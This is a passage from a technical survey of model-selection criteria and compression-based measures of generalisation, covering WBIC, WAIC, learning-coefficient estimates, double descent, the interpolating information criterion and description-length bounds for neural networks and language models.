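The term λ ln n replaces BIC's (k/2) ln n. For 10,000 of the mint's coins, BIC's penalty for a and b is 9.2 nats, while the two singular terms come to 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. BIC therefore penalizes adding the second kind of coin much too heavily. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-part code can achieve the same leading terms. It also reports Watanabe's result that predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected excess loss of about λ/n per observation, compared with k/(2n) for a regular model.

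However, λ depends on the true distribution of the data. If the faulty machine exists and makes some of the coins, a and b each have one true value and λ = 1. An analyst would therefore have to know whether the mixture is real before calculating its penalty. In 2017 Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer proposed a version of BIC that averages over the submodels that might be true, but it still needs the value of λ, or a bound on it, for each submodel.

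### How WBIC and WAIC avoid calculating λ

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), published in 2013, estimates the marginal likelihood without requiring the value of λ. Like SafeBayes, it raises the likelihood to a power β below 1, which flattens the posterior. A typical parameter setting drawn from this flatter posterior has a total loss about λ/β nats above the minimum. At β = 1/ln n, the excess is about λ ln n, which is the required penalty. WBIC is the total training log loss averaged over this posterior, and it can be computed with one run of a sampler.

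For the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses and a uniform prior, β is 0.217 and twice the WBIC is 138.9, compared with 138.8 from the exact marginal likelihood and 139.2 from BIC. WBIC captures only the leading term, so its error can be larger in singular models with a large multiplicity.

WAIC estimates prediction error instead. Its penalty is the sum, over the observations, of the posterior variance of each one's log loss. If the analyst gave one observation slightly more weight, its posterior average log loss would fall at a rate equal to that variance. The penalty therefore measures how strongly the observations influence their own predictions, much as Efron's covariance does. This relation is exact and doesn't depend on approximating the log likelihood by a parabola, so the penalty still makes sense in singular models. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the variances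 add up to about k, the number of parameters.

Watanabe's proofs assume that n grows while the model stays fixed. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, point out that this limit is uninformative when parameters outnumber observations. WAIC's variance term may remain useful where the proofs do not apply. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, showed that it still characterises the gap between training and out-of-sample error in some overparameterised settings. They also found an easily computed approximation that needs only first derivatives, and tested it on linear regressions and neural networks with more than a thousand parameters.

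### Measuring λ in neural networks

The exact value of λ is known for only a few types of network. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), these include reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear step. The paper derives an upper bound on λ for more general three-layer networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial with rational coefficients in two parameters, but practical networks have millions or billions of parameters.

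Researchers therefore estimate λ by sampling parameter settings around the trained ones, w*. The estimator turns WBIC's relation around:

λ̂ = nβ × (average training loss of the sampled settings − training loss at w*)

Both losses are per observation. An extra term in the sampling distribution keeps the sampled parameters close to w*, so the result describes one trained network rather than the whole model.

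*From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters, for which the true λ is known. Two samplers that adapt their step sizes did best on the networks with 10 million and 100 million parameters. The true λ is unknown for language models, so Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates indirectly, using public Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer permitted values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). They say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

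Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the gap may be serious. They estimated a separate λ for each of Pythia-1B's 144 components on a bracket-matching task, at 154 points in training. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, the loss was almost exactly a parabola, and everything beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of a typical estimate. The estimate also kept growing, instead of levelling off at a λ, as they made the sampling distribution favour low loss more strongly. It appears to count the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, so it depends on where the analyst puts the threshold.

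Urdshals and colleagues compared λ̂ with compressibility, and Ji and colleagues compared it with the effect of removing components. Neither comparison shows whether a network with a lower λ̂ predicts better.

### Double descent

In linear regression, training error usually reaches zero once the number of coefficients, k, equals the number of observations, n. Beyond that point infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the result depends on the fitting procedure. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Out-of-sample error often rises steeply as k approaches n, peaks there and then falls again as k increases further, a pattern known as double descent.

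Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. Degree 5 captured the curve well. Near degree 20, the polynomial passed through every point and swung wildly between them. Beyond about degree 30, the test error fell again. They suggest that an analyst could skip model selection and use a very large model, but its test error could still be higher than a good small model's, even after falling from the peak.

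The next table shows the mechanism for 100 observations with independent normal predictors. Each row is a separate regression in which all k predictors matter equally, and σ² is the noise variance.

| Coefficients | Excess error caused by noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0σ² | 0% |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0% |
| 98 | 98σ² | 0% |
| 102 | 100σ² | 2% |
| 200 | 1.0σ² | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1σ² | 90% |

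When k is close to n, there is little choice among the solutions, and fitting the noise can require enormous coefficients. With 1,000 coefficients, the minimum-norm solution spreads the noise over many small ones, which barely affect new predictions. But it also shrinks the signal, and in this example it loses nine tenths of the signal. A very large model therefore predicts well only if a few directions in the data carry most of the signal, so that little of it is lost.

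### Why AIC and BIC cannot rank interpolating models

If the noise variance is unknown, the usual formula n ln(RSS/n) gives every interpolating regression a score of minus infinity, and no finite penalty can change that. If the analyst fixes the variance in advance, all interpolating regressions have the same training loss. AIC and BIC then choose the one with the fewest coefficients, k = n, which is where test error peaks.

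The effective number of parameters cannot rank interpolating models, because they all reproduce their training outcomes exactly and so all have the same number, n. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion. It finds that every candidate stores in its weights the same amount of information about the noise, so this amount cannot rank them either. It proposes measuring how much of that information the predictions express, using models fitted to separate parts of the data. The score requires no correct labels at the selection step, but the proof that it ranks models correctly assumes that the models are free of a certain kind of systematic error.

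### Gibbs-based criteria

*Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) starts from quantities that exist for any number of parameters k and training examples n. It replaces maximum likelihood with the Gibbs algorithm, which draws parameters at random with probability proportional to the prior times e^(−β × average training loss). With log loss and β = n, the algorithm samples from the ordinary posterior.

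Their version of AIC adds the exact average gap between training and out-of-sample error to the training loss. For the Gibbs algorithm, this gap is a measure of how strongly the parameters depend on the training data, divided by β. Their version of BIC relies on another exact identity:

−ln p(data) = average log loss over the posterior + divergence of the posterior from the prior

For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, with a uniform prior, the two terms are 97.8 and 2.3 bits, which add up to the familiar 100.1. If k stays fixed while n grows, the penalties approach those of ordinary AIC and BIC.

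Chen and colleagues then tried the criteria on a random-feature model, a two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed and only the second layer is fitted. With 200 observations, the test error peaked at 200 parameters, then fell in larger models to below its level in the smaller ones, a pattern called double descent. The AIC-type quantity showed the same pattern. The BIC-type quantity did not, although it favoured large models. Ordinary BIC chose a model of moderate size, and WBIC did not track the marginal likelihood when the prior was wide.

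The prior explains much of the disagreement between the two new criteria. Changing its width affects the divergence in the BIC-type score and the out-of-sample error differently, so the model with the highest marginal likelihood may not predict best. Lotfi and colleagues found the same mismatch in image classifiers. The AIC-type quantity follows the prediction error by construction, but calculating its penalty requires knowing the source of the data, which is unknown. Chen and colleagues note that in practice one can estimate the error from validation data, but this gives up the main advantage of a criterion, which is that it needs only the training data.

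### The interpolating information criterion

*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the marginal likelihood of an interpolating model from its predictions instead of its parameters. The argument for linear regression has three steps.

1. Give each of the k coefficients an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ. If X is the table of predictors, the predictions for the n training cases are then jointly normal with covariance τS, where S = XXᵀ. Each entry of S measures how similar two cases are.
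2. Let the assumed noise shrink to zero. The marginal likelihood becomes the density that this distribution gives to the observed outcomes. Minus twice its logarithm is n ln(2πτ) + ln det S + ‖θ̂‖²/τ, where ‖θ̂‖² is the sum of squared coefficients in the minimum-norm solution.
3. Choose the τ that makes this smallest, which is ‖θ̂‖²/n. Dividing by n and dropping constants gives the interpolating information criterion (IIC):

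IIC = ln ‖θ̂‖² + (1/n) ln det S − ln n

Lower values are better, and the formula does not include k. The first term is large if the model needs large coefficients to fit the data. The second, called sharpness, is large if small changes in the coefficients have large effects on the predictions. Multiplying every predictor by 10 lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount, so the choice of units does not matter.

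The IIC favours features that make cases with similar outcomes look alike. Suppose there are two cases, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and r to the other. If both outcomes are 1, the IIC is 0 when r = 0 and −1.1 when r = 0.8, and lower is better. If the outcomes are 1 and −1, the IIC is +1.1 when r = 0.8.

Hodgkinson and colleagues call the general principle Bayesian duality. It turns an integral over k parameters into an integral over n predictions, with a prior on the predictions replacing the prior on the parameters. In BIC's derivation, the likelihood concentrates as n grows. In the dual form, for suitable priors, the prior on the predictions concentrates as k grows, so the number of parameters and the sample size exchange roles. The marginal likelihood can then increase with the number of parameters, whereas BIC's penalty always grows with it.

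Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted regressions on random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines with random frequencies, to samples of 1,000 handwritten digits. They used BIC below k = n and the IIC above it. With the region around the peak left out, the combined curve showed double descent, as the test error did.

### What the later work tested

Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, derived an upper limit on out-of-sample error that rises with the IIC. They reported no experiments. Polson and Sokolov mainly offer an explanation. When parameters outnumber observations, BIC approximates the marginal likelihood poorly, and the prior within each model does much to prevent overfitting. On this view, double descent does not contradict the principle that the marginal likelihood generally favors simpler models.

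Hu and Hodgkinson extended the formula to solutions that minimise other measures of coefficient size, including the sum of absolute values, which the lasso uses. They tested it on eight data sets with random Fourier features, varying the number of features. The rank correlation between the IIC and the test error was about 0.8 on a set of facial temperature measurements, at least 0.93 on a small set of digits, and above 0.99 on the other six.

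The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In the main example, the IIC fell steadily as Hu and Hodgkinson added features. If the test error also falls steadily, the rule "use more features" ranks the models equally well. The test with polynomial features on the temperature data was more convincing. Large models predicted poorly there, and the IIC followed the changes in test error instead of falling steadily.

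For neural networks, S in the general formula becomes a matrix built from the derivatives of every prediction with respect to every weight. The analyst also has to know which measure of coefficient size the training procedure implicitly minimises, and for most networks nobody knows this. The theory covers squared error but not the log loss usually used to train classifiers, although an analyst could score class probabilities by squared error instead.

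### What an analyst can use today

For mixtures and other hidden-variable models with many more observations than parameters, WAIC and Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out are practical choices for prediction. If the analyst wants the marginal likelihood, WBIC approximates it reasonably well. Ordinary BIC is easier to calculate, but it tends to choose too few components because λ is at most k/2.

Linear regressions that interpolate have an exact shortcut for leave-one-out. The usual leverage formula gives zero divided by zero here. For the minimum-norm solution, the error in predicting observation i from the others is instead

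(S⁻¹y)ᵢ / (S⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where y holds the outcomes. This takes one matrix inversion, whatever the number of coefficients. In the example with two outcomes of 1, it gives an error of 0.2 when r = 0.8 and 1 when r = 0, which agrees with the IIC's ranking. Unlike the IIC, it estimates the prediction error directly, so it is the better default. The IIC is worth calculating as a second opinion on such models, since its tests so far are on linear regressions with random or polynomial features.

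For neural networks, testing on held-out data is still the dependable way to estimate how well a model will predict. Estimates of λ can help researchers compare stages in the training of one network, provided they check that the sampled settings leave the network's predictions unchanged.

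## Compression as a measure of generalisation in neural networks

Prequential codes need neither a parameter count nor a likelihood with a single peak, so they suit neural networks better than AIC, BIC or normalised maximum likelihood. Retraining a network after every observation would take too long, so researchers work in blocks:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training procedure, the random seed and the order of the data. Both already have the inputs, such as images, so only the labels need encoding.
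2. The sender encodes the first block of labels with equal probabilities for all classes.
3. Both sides train the network on that block. The sender then encodes the second block with the network's predictions, which takes as many bits as their log loss.
4. Both sides train on the first two blocks, the sender encodes the third, and so on to the end of the data.

With K classes and n₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

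n₁ log₂ K + Σ (log loss on block t + 1 of the network trained on blocks 1 to t)

The blocks usually grow with the amount of data already sent, because 100 extra examples improve a network much more after the first 200 than after the first 20,000.

### Blier and Ollivier's comparison of codes

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compared this code with others on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. If all ten classes are given equal probability, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

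| Code | Kilobits for all labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, no network | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, only 2,900 adjustable numbers | over 93 | 70% |
| Variational | 89 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 45 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they count only the weights. Even so, sending the weights of an accurate network takes far more bits than sending the labels without any network. The prequential code is about a quarter as long as the uniform code, and the network that produced it was also one of the most accurate.

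A variational code describes each weight by a normal distribution instead of an exact number. Its length is the expected training loss plus the divergence of these distributions from a prior, so a weight takes few bits if its exact value hardly matters. Training can minimise this length directly, but the code Blier and Ollivier obtained this way was twice as long as the prequential code, and the networks with the shortest variational codes were small and inaccurate. (The accuracy is 66.5% in their table and 61.6% in their text.) Changing the width of the prior made little difference. They did not determine whether the problem came from the optimisation, the normal approximation or the Bayesian mixture code that the variational code approximates.

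Memorisation can be detected from code lengths. Ordinary training can fit random labels perfectly, but no code can compress them by more than a few bits, except by rare luck. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on randomly labelled handwritten digits by minimising the variational code length, the length settled at that of a uniform code, and the weights held no information about the labels. With the true labels, the code was much shorter, and about half of it described the weights.

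The catch-up phenomenon also appears in neural networks. The best network for CIFAR-10 predicted new labels better than giving every class equal probability after 1,000 images, but its total code length became shorter than that baseline's only after 5,000. Switching between models reduced the extra code length from early predictions, even when the models were copies of one network that had stopped training at different times.

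### Regret as a predictor of the generalisation gap

AIC counts parameters to estimate the gap between a network's training and test performance. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, 2026) tried to predict this gap from the regret of the prequential code. They define regret as the code length minus the final network's total log loss on its training labels. For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100, with a uniform prior, the regret is 100.1 − 97.1 = 3.0 bits.

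They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs for each of 27 combinations of depth, batch size and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training). The 20 runs used five subsets of 15,000 images, with four random seeds for each subset. The code used 40 blocks, starting with 100 images. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the Pearson correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in log loss or in classification error. The best of the rival measures, which estimate how much information a network's weights and internal activations hold about the data, reached 0.84 for log loss and 0.72 for classification error. An estimate based on the weights alone reached 0.25 and 0.08.

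Yang and colleagues found a similarly strong relation in 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of these networks had negative regret, meaning that, on average, each final network predicted its training labels worse than its earlier versions had predicted labels they had not yet been trained on. These three were badly underfitted, with strong weight decay and training accuracies below 25%. The theory does not cover them because it treats regret as the length of a description, which cannot be negative.

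Some correlation is to be expected from the definitions. Per training example,

regret = average block loss − final training loss

gap = final test loss − final training loss

and therefore

regret = gap + (average block loss − final test loss)

Regret consists of the gap and a second part that is larger for networks that learn slowly. Calculating regret doesn't require a test set, but every block after the first tests the network on labels it has not yet trained on, so regret is a kind of forward validation.

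Using only the last block would be simpler. A network trained on the other 13,200 images predicts the roughly 1,800 images in this block, and subtracting its training loss from its loss on the block estimates the gap directly. The comparison by Yang and colleagues includes no validation loss of this kind, so it doesn't show that the other 39 blocks add anything useful. With the published schedule, the full procedure also takes about six times as much computation as training the final network once. The 540 networks represent only 27 settings, so they are weaker evidence than 540 different settings would be.

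### The theory behind the regret

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights. The condition is that the network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as could an observer who knows the images, the training procedure and the final weights. The code for the weights reflects how they would vary if new labels for the same images were drawn from the true distribution.

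This condition is hard to meet. If every set of labels leads to slightly different weights, as seems likely with millions of weights stored to several digits, the observer can identify the labels from the weights with certainty. The network then meets the condition only if its training loss is exactly zero. Yang and colleagues accept that the condition fails when the weights almost identify the labels, and that nobody can check it directly for a real network.

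From this result they derive a bound on test errors when a random split divides m + n cases into m for training and n for testing. The bound excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. Consider a network that makes no training errors but gets every test case wrong. The split must have put exactly those n cases in the test set. If R is the expected regret and δ the accepted risk,

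probability of that split = 1/C(m + n, m)

threshold = 1/C(m + n, m) × (δ/2) × 2^(−2R/δ)

The threshold is always the smaller of the two, so the bound never excludes a test error of 100%, however low the regret. Training errors only make the worst split more probable. The bound is this weak because of the factor 1/C(m + n, m), which encodes the choice of training cases. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying which images are in the training set takes about 39,000 bits. The version of the bound for randomised training contains the same factor and is also trivial. The evidence for regret as a predictor is therefore the correlation, since neither version of the bound gives a useful guarantee.

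### Excess description length

Subtracting the test loss instead of the training loss isolates the other part of the regret. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

excess description length = prequential code length − n × (final test loss per example)

Excess description length measures how many extra bits the labels took because the model was not yet fully trained. It counts only learning that improves predictions on new data. For the coin, the predicted chance of heads after all 100 tosses is 61/102, or 0.598. If the real chance is 0.6, the expected loss on 100 new tosses is 97.1 bits and the excess description length is 3.0 bits. If the coin is fair, the expected loss is 102.8 bits and the excess is −2.7 bits. The regret is 3.0 bits in both cases, because it depends only on the observed tosses.

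Individual values can thus be negative by chance, but Donoway and colleagues prove that the average cannot be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. A clearly negative average is a sign that training has damaged generalisation, for instance by continuing too long. Donoway and colleagues put the average at zero for random labels, since there is nothing general to learn. This is right for a model that keeps giving every class the same probability, but a model that memorises the labels usually also becomes overconfident about new cases, which would push the average below zero.

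The measure was designed for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. Fine-tuning may teach a language model a new skill or bring out one it already had. The difference matters for safety, because people with little data and computing power could bring out a dangerous skill that is already present.

Test scores before and after training don't distinguish the two cases. Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. One stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.5, so its excess description length is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The other improves steadily throughout, so its excess is about 750 bits. Training probably only selected among skills the first model already had.

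Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally plausible, and only one of them predicts the label that occurs. The model gave this label a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding it takes 10 bits, and this single example eliminates all the other rules. Donoway and colleagues state that a label contributes at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels, but that limit applies to the average over labels, and a surprising label can exceed it.

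Teaching should look different when a skill has several components. If a task involves ten concepts that appear at random with equal frequency, it takes 29 examples on average for all of them to appear. The bits absorbed per example may rise until most of the concepts have appeared, then fall. Learning the required answer format can produce a misleading early burst, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They illustrate these patterns with toy models and leave experiments on real language models to a companion paper.

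### How the preferred feature changes with the amount of data

A network can often predict the same labels in several ways. It might recognise a water bird by its shape or by the water behind it, and the water is usually easier to learn. The tendency of networks to settle on simple functions is known as simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it with a two-part code. If describing a rule takes B bits, and its predictions lose e bits per example more than the best possible ones, its total for N examples exceeds the unavoidable loss by

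B + eN

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.3 bits per example, while the shape rule takes 2,000 bits and has a loss of 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter total below 1,900/0.2 = 9,500 examples. Above that, the shape rule does, so more data helps a network stop relying on a shortcut like the background.

More data can also do harm. A still longer rule might combine the bird's shape with faint marks that reveal which camera took the picture. If those marks predict the labels in the training data, this rule gives the shortest total once there is enough data, but it may fail on pictures from a new camera. The shape rule gives the shortest total at intermediate sample sizes, so a network that follows the theory would cope best with new cameras if it trained on a sample in that range.

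Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five. They coloured the digits as an easy but unreliable clue, and added watermarks from a bank of random patterns as a more predictive clue that was harder to learn. To estimate B for each feature, they shuffled the others, trained a network on the shuffled data and subtracted its final loss from the prequential code length. They then trained networks on the full images with different amounts of data and recorded when the main feature changed.

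The predicted and observed sample sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched from colour to shape with less data when the colours were less reliable, and from shape to watermarks with more data when the bank of watermarks was larger. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next.

In this experiment, B measures how much data a network needs to learn a feature. The result shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which feature a network will use when all are available. It is weaker evidence that networks generally learn the shortest description. Marty and colleagues also note that real images rarely contain such neatly separate features.

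### Training for a short description

If short descriptions predict well, it seems natural to train networks to have them. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved that suitable training objectives exist for transformers, the type of network used in most language models. As the network's size and depth increase, the minimum of such an objective comes within a constant of the length of the best two-part code for any data set. The proof uses a transformer that imitates a general-purpose computer, so its weights need hardly more bits than the program it runs.

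The practical version is a variational code in which many weights share a prior made of several normal distributions, so weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to encode. Shaw and colleagues tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a series of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They also built a solution by hand to check whether the objective would favour it.

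| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training loss in bits | Accuracy on longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified the training series perfectly, but only the hand-built one worked on longer series. The objective strongly favours this solution, whose weights take about 3,000 times fewer bits, but training from random weights never came close to it. In a smaller network on a simpler task, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the prior, which had collapsed into a single peak and no longer rewarded clustering. The objective was sound in these tests, but training failed to find its minimum.

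This result also suggests that ordinary training does not always find the best compression by itself. On parity, a network trained on log loss alone did little better than chance on longer series, even though the same architecture could represent a short, perfect solution.

### Guarantees for image classifiers

The Occam bound on a rule's out-of-sample error is uninformative if the rule's description is too long. Most networks take many millions of bits to store, so researchers look for networks with much shorter descriptions.

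*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces progress on generalisation bounds for image classifiers. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative bound for a small network with randomised weights on handwritten digits. Zhou and colleagues later obtained one for a network trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet by compressing the network. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds in 2022 by training the weights along only a limited number of directions and then rounding the result.

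Two networks in Blier and Ollivier's comparison show how loose the guarantees can be. A network for handwritten digits with only 290 adjustable numbers, stored at 32 bits each, takes 9,280 bits. With 60,000 training images and a 5% risk, its allowance is 23 percentage points. Its test error was about 10%, so if its training error was similar, the guaranteed limit on test error is about 33%. The CIFAR-10 network has 2,900 adjustable numbers and an allowance of 80 points. Adding a training error of around 30% takes the limit above 100%, so the bound is trivial.

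These guarantees apply to the compressed or randomised network. The original, which people would normally use, may behave differently.

### Guarantees for language models

Language models raise two further problems, because log loss has no upper limit and the words of a text are not independent. Researchers cap the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the predictions. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that the first informative bounds, from 2024, treated each document as one observation. Later work got far more observations by using individual tokens (words or parts of words), with a version of the theory that allows for dependence.

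A shorter code for the model also tightens these bounds. The prequential code is unsuitable here because most of it encodes the unpredictable part of the text. In the coin example, the code takes 100.1 bits, nearly all of which describe the order of heads and tails. Subtracting the final loss leaves 3.0 bits, which is a reasonable estimate of how much the model learned. But no receiver could rebuild the model from those 3.0 bits, so they are not a code for it.

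*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a valid alternative that describes a student model trained on texts it generates itself, directed by a teacher trained on real data.

1. The sender and the receiver use the same random seed, so both can generate the same list of candidate texts from the student.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen text a random draw from the teacher, and transmits only its position in the list.
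3. Both sides train the student on that text and repeat the process.

If the teacher and the student largely agree, one of the first candidates will do, and its position takes few bits to encode. The average number of bits is close to the divergence of the student's distribution from the teacher's. Searching the list would take impossibly long, but researchers can calculate the code length without searching, using about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. In tests with 100 million parameters, the code took between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code.

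For a given loss, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones, the opposite of what a parameter count suggests. Qiu and colleagues report about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a computing budget. The previous best bounds used 4 bits per parameter. In nats per token, the bound adds to the training loss a penalty of

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

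where C is the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. With 50,257 different tokens, 4 bits per parameter give a penalty of 2.0 nats even without the Σ term, and 1 bit gives 0.64.

That is a large improvement, but the limit is still loose. A rise of 0.64 nats cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token by about half, on a geometric average, whereas the measured gap is usually close to zero when a model sees each token only once. The code length per parameter kept falling as the models grew, and if that trend continues, the penalty will approach zero. The guarantee applies to the student, so anyone who wants one for an existing model has to distil it into a student first.

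The bound also sensibly indicated a risk in repeating data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model on the same 100 million tokens many times, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass.

A prompt takes fewer bits to describe than a network's weights, and if someone chooses only the prompt for a fixed language model, only the prompt needs encoding. A prompt of 20 tokens takes 312 bits if all 50,000 possible tokens get equal probability, so with 1,000 labelled examples the allowance is 33 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that uninformative priors like this one can make bounds trivial in small samples, and uses more informative ones. If a code fixed in advance needs only 4 bits per token for natural wording, the prompt takes 80 bits and the allowance falls to 17 points.

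### When a code length is worth computing

A test score estimates how well a network will predict more accurately than a compression bound does. If a finished classifier is tested on 1,000 held-out cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above its test error. None of the compression bounds above is nearly as tight for a comparable amount of data. They are mainly useful for helping to explain why large networks generalise at all.

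Prequential code lengths are more useful when the speed of learning matters, as it does for probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. Two probes may reach the same accuracy even though one needed far more examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore scores probes by their code length, using either a prequential or a variational code. Excess description length serves a similar purpose in fine-tuning and adds little work, because the losses from the first pass through the data are already available.

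Researchers can also use code lengths to compare data sets. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of several kinds of data. The models learned little from random or repeating strings, much more from images and the most from text. Test loss could not have produced this ranking, because it is high for random strings and low for repeating ones, even though models learn little from either.

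To predict a generalisation gap, an analyst should try the loss on the last block before computing the regret, because the last-block loss takes a fraction of the work. A report of a code length should also give the training procedure, the block sizes and the order of the data, because changing any of them can change the result. To compare two networks, the analyst should use the same order for both or average over several orders.
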